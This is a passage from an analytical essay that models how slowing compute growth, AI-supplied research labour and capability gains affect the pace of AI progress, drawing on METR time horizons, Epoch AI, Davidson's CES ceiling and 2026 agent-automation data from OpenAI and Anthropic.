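| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
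| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait for a new computing cluster. The delay slows growth because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Without these longer waits, OpenAI's trend would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Taking them into account, Epoch AI expected one around 2035.

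Spending has since grown faster than the trend this forecast was meant to correct. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute, valued in dollars, was growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because OpenAI may have ordered much of the 2026 capacity before the forecast appeared. Some builders have also worked faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years.

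Electricity may become a tighter limit, since large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower but still very fast.

Chips are scarce too. By May 2026, rental prices had risen about 30 per cent that year, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. But chips can be scarce at current prices while their supply still grows. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the chip supply in 2030 could support a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times as large as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

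Limits on the length of training runs could also slow the growth of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, with about a third of that growth coming from longer runs. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely. Once runs stop lengthening, compute growth would fall to about 3.4-fold a year unless developers expand their hardware faster.

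METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and saw no evidence of major obstacles in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. A slowdown looks more likely towards the end of the decade than in 2027, but the date depends mainly on how much investors are willing to spend.

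### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's paper on compute slowdowns measures progress by METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

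Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute, then

g_horizon = ε × (g_training + g_algorithms)

The second step uses the ideas production function with experiment compute as its only input. Once growth settles down, algorithmic efficiency grows at the return to research, λ/β, multiplied by the growth rate of experiment compute. The third step assumes that training and experiments each take a constant fraction of all research and development compute, so both grow at the same rate, g_K. Putting the steps together gives

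g_horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g_K

If ε and λ/β are constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, from which the paper infers that ε is constant.

The paper's estimates are 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon's log growth rate is 0.454 × 1.95 × 1.39 ≈ 1.23, so the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the observed trend. If compute only doubles every year, compute's log growth rate is half as large, so the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

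The steady trends would look the same if algorithms had improved for reasons unrelated to compute. If efficiency would have grown at its actual rate of about 1.3 a year regardless of experiment compute, halving compute growth would slow only the growth of training runs, and the horizon's growth rate would fall by 26 per cent instead of 50. We can't tell from the two trends which figure is right, because that depends on why algorithms improve.

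### Adding researchers

The model in the paper's appendix makes research effort depend on staff as well as experiment compute. Halving compute growth doesn't change staff growth in this version, so the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The stated inputs (a labour elasticity of 0.67, a return to research of 0.95 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year) give a slightly different answer. The paper doesn't state the compute growth rate used here, but rates between 3.3- and 5-fold a year give a fall of 42 to 44 per cent. Compute would have to grow 7.8-fold a year to give 45 per cent, which is faster than the estimates for OpenAI.

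The labour elasticity of 0.67 appears to be a slip, as described earlier. If 0.67 is used as the compute elasticity instead, the fall is larger, at about 47 per cent. The table shows the result for several elasticities if compute quadruples every year and the return to research stays at 0.95.

| Compute elasticity in research | Fall in horizon growth, staff growing 1.6-fold | Same, staff growing 2.3-fold |
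|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (from OpenAI's budget) | 47% | 45% |
| 0.33 (as in the appendix) | 43% | 39% |
| 0.20 (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 41% | 36% |

Halving compute growth removes more than a third of the horizon's growth, even if research has a compute elasticity of only 0.2. The slowdown is still large because a small elasticity in research doesn't reduce the direct benefit of larger training runs.

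### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when their horizons are plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same in every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They measured the Llama horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than usual, and also estimated horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

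A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The fit covered 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained Llama 3.1 models of every size on the same data. Adjusting for this inefficiency raised the share explained to 95 per cent.

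The paper does not treat these results as decisive, because they come from only two families. They also test only the direct benefit of larger training runs. Algorithms are the same within each family, so the results can't show whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the more doubtful half of the argument.

Some levelling off remained after the adjustment. When the team allowed ε to decline as compute grew, the fit improved slightly, to 97 per cent, but the forecasts changed a lot. The forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon, relative to the simple trend, grew from two years with a constant ε to seven years.

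### Projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–30 rate, and that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–25 rate. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, and models reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

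The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If the growth rate of the time horizon halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2030, and one due in 2032 arrives in 2036. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The gap is 3.4 doublings, which take two years at the old pace but four years if they all happen after the slowdown, as they would for distant milestones.

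Horizons measured since then have exceeded the old trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. Under the old trend of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from 3 hours to only 5.4. In May 2026, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!), compared with about 7 hours under the old trend.

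These measurements are very noisy. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which just includes the old trend, and METR calls any result above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too easy for such models. The results also don't test the projected delays, because the forecast compute slowdown hasn't begun.

They do raise doubts about strict proportionality. By the paper's estimates, going from 3 to 16 hours in nine months would require compute to grow about 12-fold a year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models on several measures. Reasoning models arrived together with more inference compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning, and the equation has no separate term for either. If something other than compute growth can double the pace, it could also offset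 part of a slowdown in compute growth.

METR's tasks may also exaggerate the acceleration, because they are self-contained and easy to check. Naam uses OpenAI's internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

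### Stopping compute growth altogether

The AI Futures Project has used its model to estimate what happens in a more extreme case, in which training and experiment compute both stop growing. The estimates are for when an "automated coder" arrives, meaning an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, this happens in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If growth stops at the start of 2027, it happens in 2039, twelve years after the stop instead of three. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it happens in March 2031, only about a year late.

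A rough calculation explains the fourfold slowdown. About half of progress comes from larger training runs, and that half disappears when training compute stops growing. The other half comes from better algorithms. Growth in experiment compute accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the growth in research effort, so without it effort grows at only 30 per cent of its previous rate. Algorithmic progress eventually slows to about 30 per cent of its former pace too, but it averages about half that former pace over the first twelve years. Overall progress in those years therefore averages about a quarter of its previous rate.

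The lag arises because researchers keep the chips they already have, so progress slows only as ideas get harder to find. The next table uses the ideas production function and Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI to estimate algorithmic progress if compute is frozen while staff still grows 2.3-fold a year. It shows progress in log terms, as a percentage of what it would have been without the freeze, for two values of λ, the exponent for diminishing returns to parallel research.

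| Period after compute stops growing | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 73% | 84% |
| First 3 years | 54% | 66% |
| First 12 years | 34% | 43% |
| Eventual yearly pace | 24% | 24% |

A late stop in compute growth does little harm because most of the lost progress would have come after the milestone. If growth stops about a year before the milestone, researchers still make most of the algorithmic progress they would have made anyway, and they benefit from two more years of compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag in their forecasts. This omission matters little while compute grows quickly, but it would exaggerate the early effect of a complete stop.

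A cut in existing compute slows progress much sooner. In another calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, a company loses nine-tenths of its research and development compute and then keeps the rest constant. Progress is about six times slower than if the company had frozen its compute at its original level, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company can still improve its algorithms, and a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces research effort only about 2.5-fold.

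All these dates depend on how close the milestone was to begin with, and the group has repeatedly moved its estimate earlier. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

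If they are right, stopping compute growth in early 2027 would have an effect similar to the one calculated earlier for 2029, and the delay would probably be far shorter than nine years. But the model's reliability is uncertain. In August, even its most aggressive settings gave a less than 4 per cent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now infers from METR's report.

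## What if AI makes research labour the fastest-growing input?

Compute supplied most of the past growth in AI research wherever it grew much faster than the number of researchers. Labour could become the main source of growth if AI systems take over research work. A company can run many copies of an AI system at once, so its *effective research labour* (its staff plus the equivalent in AI work) could grow faster than its compute. If labour also has the larger elasticity, it would contribute more than compute to growth in AI research.

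With a labour elasticity of 0.8, ten times as much effective labour multiplies research output by 10^0.8, or 6.3, without any extra compute. A company would need 10,000 times as much compute to get the same gain from compute alone, at an elasticity of 0.2.

The break-even rule also works in reverse. Labour contributes more than compute when

g_L / g_K > α / (1−α)

If α, the exponent on compute, is 0.2 and compute quadruples every year, effective labour has to grow by only 41 per cent a year to contribute as much to output growth as compute does. If α is two-thirds, roughly the value implied by OpenAI's budget, labour has to grow 16-fold a year to match compute's contribution. At that value, a tenfold rise in labour with compute held fixed multiplies output by only 2.2.

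### From more code to more research

These calculations treat an AI system as an extra researcher who can do every part of the job, but current systems help much more with some parts than with others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold rise in code would do for researchers' overall productivity, using a Cobb-Douglas function of code and all other work. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their productivity rises by a factor of

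8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Code may be a poorer substitute for other work than this function assumes. With an elasticity of substitution of one-third, the same rise in code would make researchers only 1.4 times as productive, because they would still have to plan experiments and interpret the results themselves.

Even the 2.8-fold gain in labour would raise research output only 2.3-fold at a labour elasticity of 0.8, and 1.4-fold at an elasticity of one-third. Large numbers of AI workers also duplicate one another's work. The AI Futures Project's model takes the square root of coding labour by default, so a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as many.

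### The ceiling on extra labour

If compute and labour are complements, the gain from extra labour has an upper limit. Tom Davidson calculates it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the CES function with compute fixed at one:

F = [a + (1−a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves

maximum speed = a^(1/ρ)

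This is the fastest that algorithms could improve, as a multiple of today's pace, with unlimited AI researchers of any ability. Davidson gives compute and labour equal starting weights, so *a* is 0.5.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
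| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4, to argue that an acceleration driven by software alone would soon die out. With that value, algorithms could never improve more than about six times as fast as today. Progress would then slow, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer rise. Estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum of about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

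The ceiling also depends heavily on compute's starting elasticity. If ρ is −0.4 and the elasticity starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the ceiling rises from 6 to 56. If the elasticity starts at two-thirds, the ceiling falls to 2.8. A small compute elasticity therefore delays the bottleneck but doesn't remove it.

The AI Futures Project's model caps the gain from unlimited coding labour at 15 times. With equal starting weights, that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26. The cap applies to coding, and better judgement about which experiments to run can speed up research further.

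### Objections to the ceiling

Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. That gain alone is about equal to the whole ceiling when ρ is −0.4.

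Companies could also change how they do research if labour became abundant. The researchers who told Forethought that experiments would limit progress even with 900 times as much cognitive labour also thought that such a workforce could learn much more from the same compute by designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales and choosing projects more carefully. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because the company would also need compute to test its new methods.

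A stronger objection is that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This saving doesn't help if only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, because the largest models keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress.

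He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the ceiling has little effect during the first tenfold rise in labour but a large effect after a thousandfold rise. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

Ryan Greenblatt challenges the ceiling with a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens. Their brains work ten times more slowly than human brains, and their best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If the aliens used Davidson's formula with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, they would conclude that no workforce could make them more than six times as fast, which would be strange given how far their staff are from the best possible.

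Davidson answers this kind of example by saying that equal weights would be wrong for a company already short of labour, and the arithmetic supports him. If the weights are equal at OpenAI today, cutting its labour to a tenth would reduce progress to 24 per cent of its current pace and compute's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.28. With the corrected weights, the aliens' ceiling is 23 times their own pace, which is the same absolute speed as OpenAI's ceiling. The formula is consistent, but anyone using it has to know how scarce labour already is.

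The thought experiment is a stronger objection to the theory that only experiments near the frontier count. If those experiments and labour were strong complements, more compute would be almost useless to the aliens, because they couldn't keep up with the experiments they could already run. But surely they could use it to make each experiment larger or to search automatically through many designs. Davidson thinks this is probably the best argument against the theory, though not a decisive one.

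### AI labour runs on compute

The ceiling argument holds compute fixed while labour grows, but AI researchers themselves run on inference compute. Suppose AI labour grows in proportion to the compute that runs it, and AI supplies a share s of all effective labour. With a direct compute elasticity of 0.2, one per cent more compute of every kind raises research effort by

0.2 + 0.8 × s per cent

Compute's total elasticity is 0.2 when people do all the research work, 0.6 when AI does half of it, and 1 when AI does all of it. The elasticity of experiment compute stays at 0.2 throughout. Growth accounting would record most of the gain as growth in labour, even though the company obtained that labour by buying chips.

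A company that can't get more chips has to run AI researchers on chips it would otherwise use for experiments. Moving half its experiment compute to AI researchers would reduce its research effort by 13 per cent if the compute elasticity is 0.2, or by 37 per cent if it is two-thirds, before counting the work those AI researchers do.

OpenAI has already moved a lot of compute into AI research labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Over 250 working days that is $600,000, well above the roughly $350,000 a junior researcher there earns, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices.

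### What the agents did in 2026

The November report also estimates how often *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

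Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. If these tasks are complements, the ones that agents do badly will limit the overall gain. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the least automatable tasks will become the important bottlenecks, and that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

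AI agents are also far from highly reliable on longer tasks. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour. People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described developing ideas with the company's coding agent.

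These figures don't measure how much effective labour the agents added. By October, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If an agent workday were as productive as a person's, effective labour would have grown 4.4-fold over that period. If it were a tenth as productive, effective labour would have grown 1.5-fold. With a labour elasticity of 0.8, research output would have risen 3.3-fold in the first case and 1.4-fold in the second. With an elasticity of one-third, the increases would have been 1.6-fold and 1.1-fold.

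One of OpenAI's surveys bears directly on the elasticities. Researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If the two sacrifices are equally costly, then

(compute elasticity) / (labour elasticity) = ln(1/0.6) / ln(1/0.7) ≈ 1.4

Rescaled to sum to one, the elasticities are 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour, close to the values from OpenAI's 2024 budget. The answers also imply that the agents raise a team's output by about 23 per cent. This evidence is rough because the question was hypothetical and people may be easier to spare while agents can do their work.

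The effect looks larger at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's more exact figure for the company's recent acceleration as 1.9-fold. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80 per cent of this to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. That would mean AI raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

If half of progress comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't affect, algorithmic progress must have sped up 2.4-fold to produce this result. That speed-up would take about three times as much effective labour at an elasticity of 0.8, and 14 times as much at one-third. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at around 12-fold, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears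 to explain much of the acceleration.

Some forecasters had expected AI to help less. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed smaller gains from AI before full automation.

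### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

A faster pace doesn't mean that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

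They set the return to research at one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They assume that a rise of one in the natural log of either algorithmic efficiency or training compute adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

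Making algorithms twice as efficient improves a model by 4.5 points. If that improvement doubles research effort, and the doubled effort eventually doubles efficiency again, the process can continue without more staff or chips.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They combine that difference with a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude, which gives

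4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only 48 per cent, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a nearly 12-fold gain.

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and labour is only one input to research. If the labour elasticity is one-third, quadrupling labour raises research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point.

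The latest gains may be larger than the average. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a 4.5-point rise takes about four months. The 12-fold gain in Anthropic's polls was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. If these reports are accurate, a doubling in a few months would be close to the threshold, but only if research effort rose as much as the staff's own productivity.

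The threshold is uncertain too. Ho guesses that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If so, and research effort still triples, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the estimated gain of 9 per cent. But if new algorithms give their full benefit only in larger training runs, extra efficiency adds fewer than 6.5 points when training compute is fixed, and the threshold rises.

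### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that a single capability score combines. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough.

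Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. Even unlimited AI labour would then raise research output by a factor of at most

(1/0.5)^(1/(1−0.61)) ≈ 5.9

because people still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 per cent of tasks, the limit would be about 370.

If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the gain in research output is also limited, because a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. If its chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it employs 1,000 people, its research output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do.

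Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon and the distribution of task lengths. At baseline, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return to research is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed one for the acceleration to occur. Both exceed one in 49 per cent of simulations that vary the inputs within their plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The finding that efficiency has the lower return is firmer, and holds in 80 per cent of simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

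The model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, and including it makes the condition harder to meet. The efficiency return of 1.07 is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by staff growth of 0.86, which attributes all past gains to staff. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's experiment compute grew at 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. If those rates applied here, and compute then stayed fixed while AI labour grew in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would lead to 0.27 of another doubling at a labour elasticity of one-third, and 0.78 at 0.8.

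Allowing for experiments that need less compute, as Davidson proposes, raises these values to 0.52 and 0.82. The increase is limited because experiments also came to need less compute in the past, so research effort must have grown faster than the raw inputs. If efficiency grows at 2.02 a year, the top of Tadepalli's range, progress would accelerate by itself with a labour elasticity of 0.8. With an elasticity of one-third, it would do so only if AI researchers also became better at their work in ways the efficiency estimates miss.
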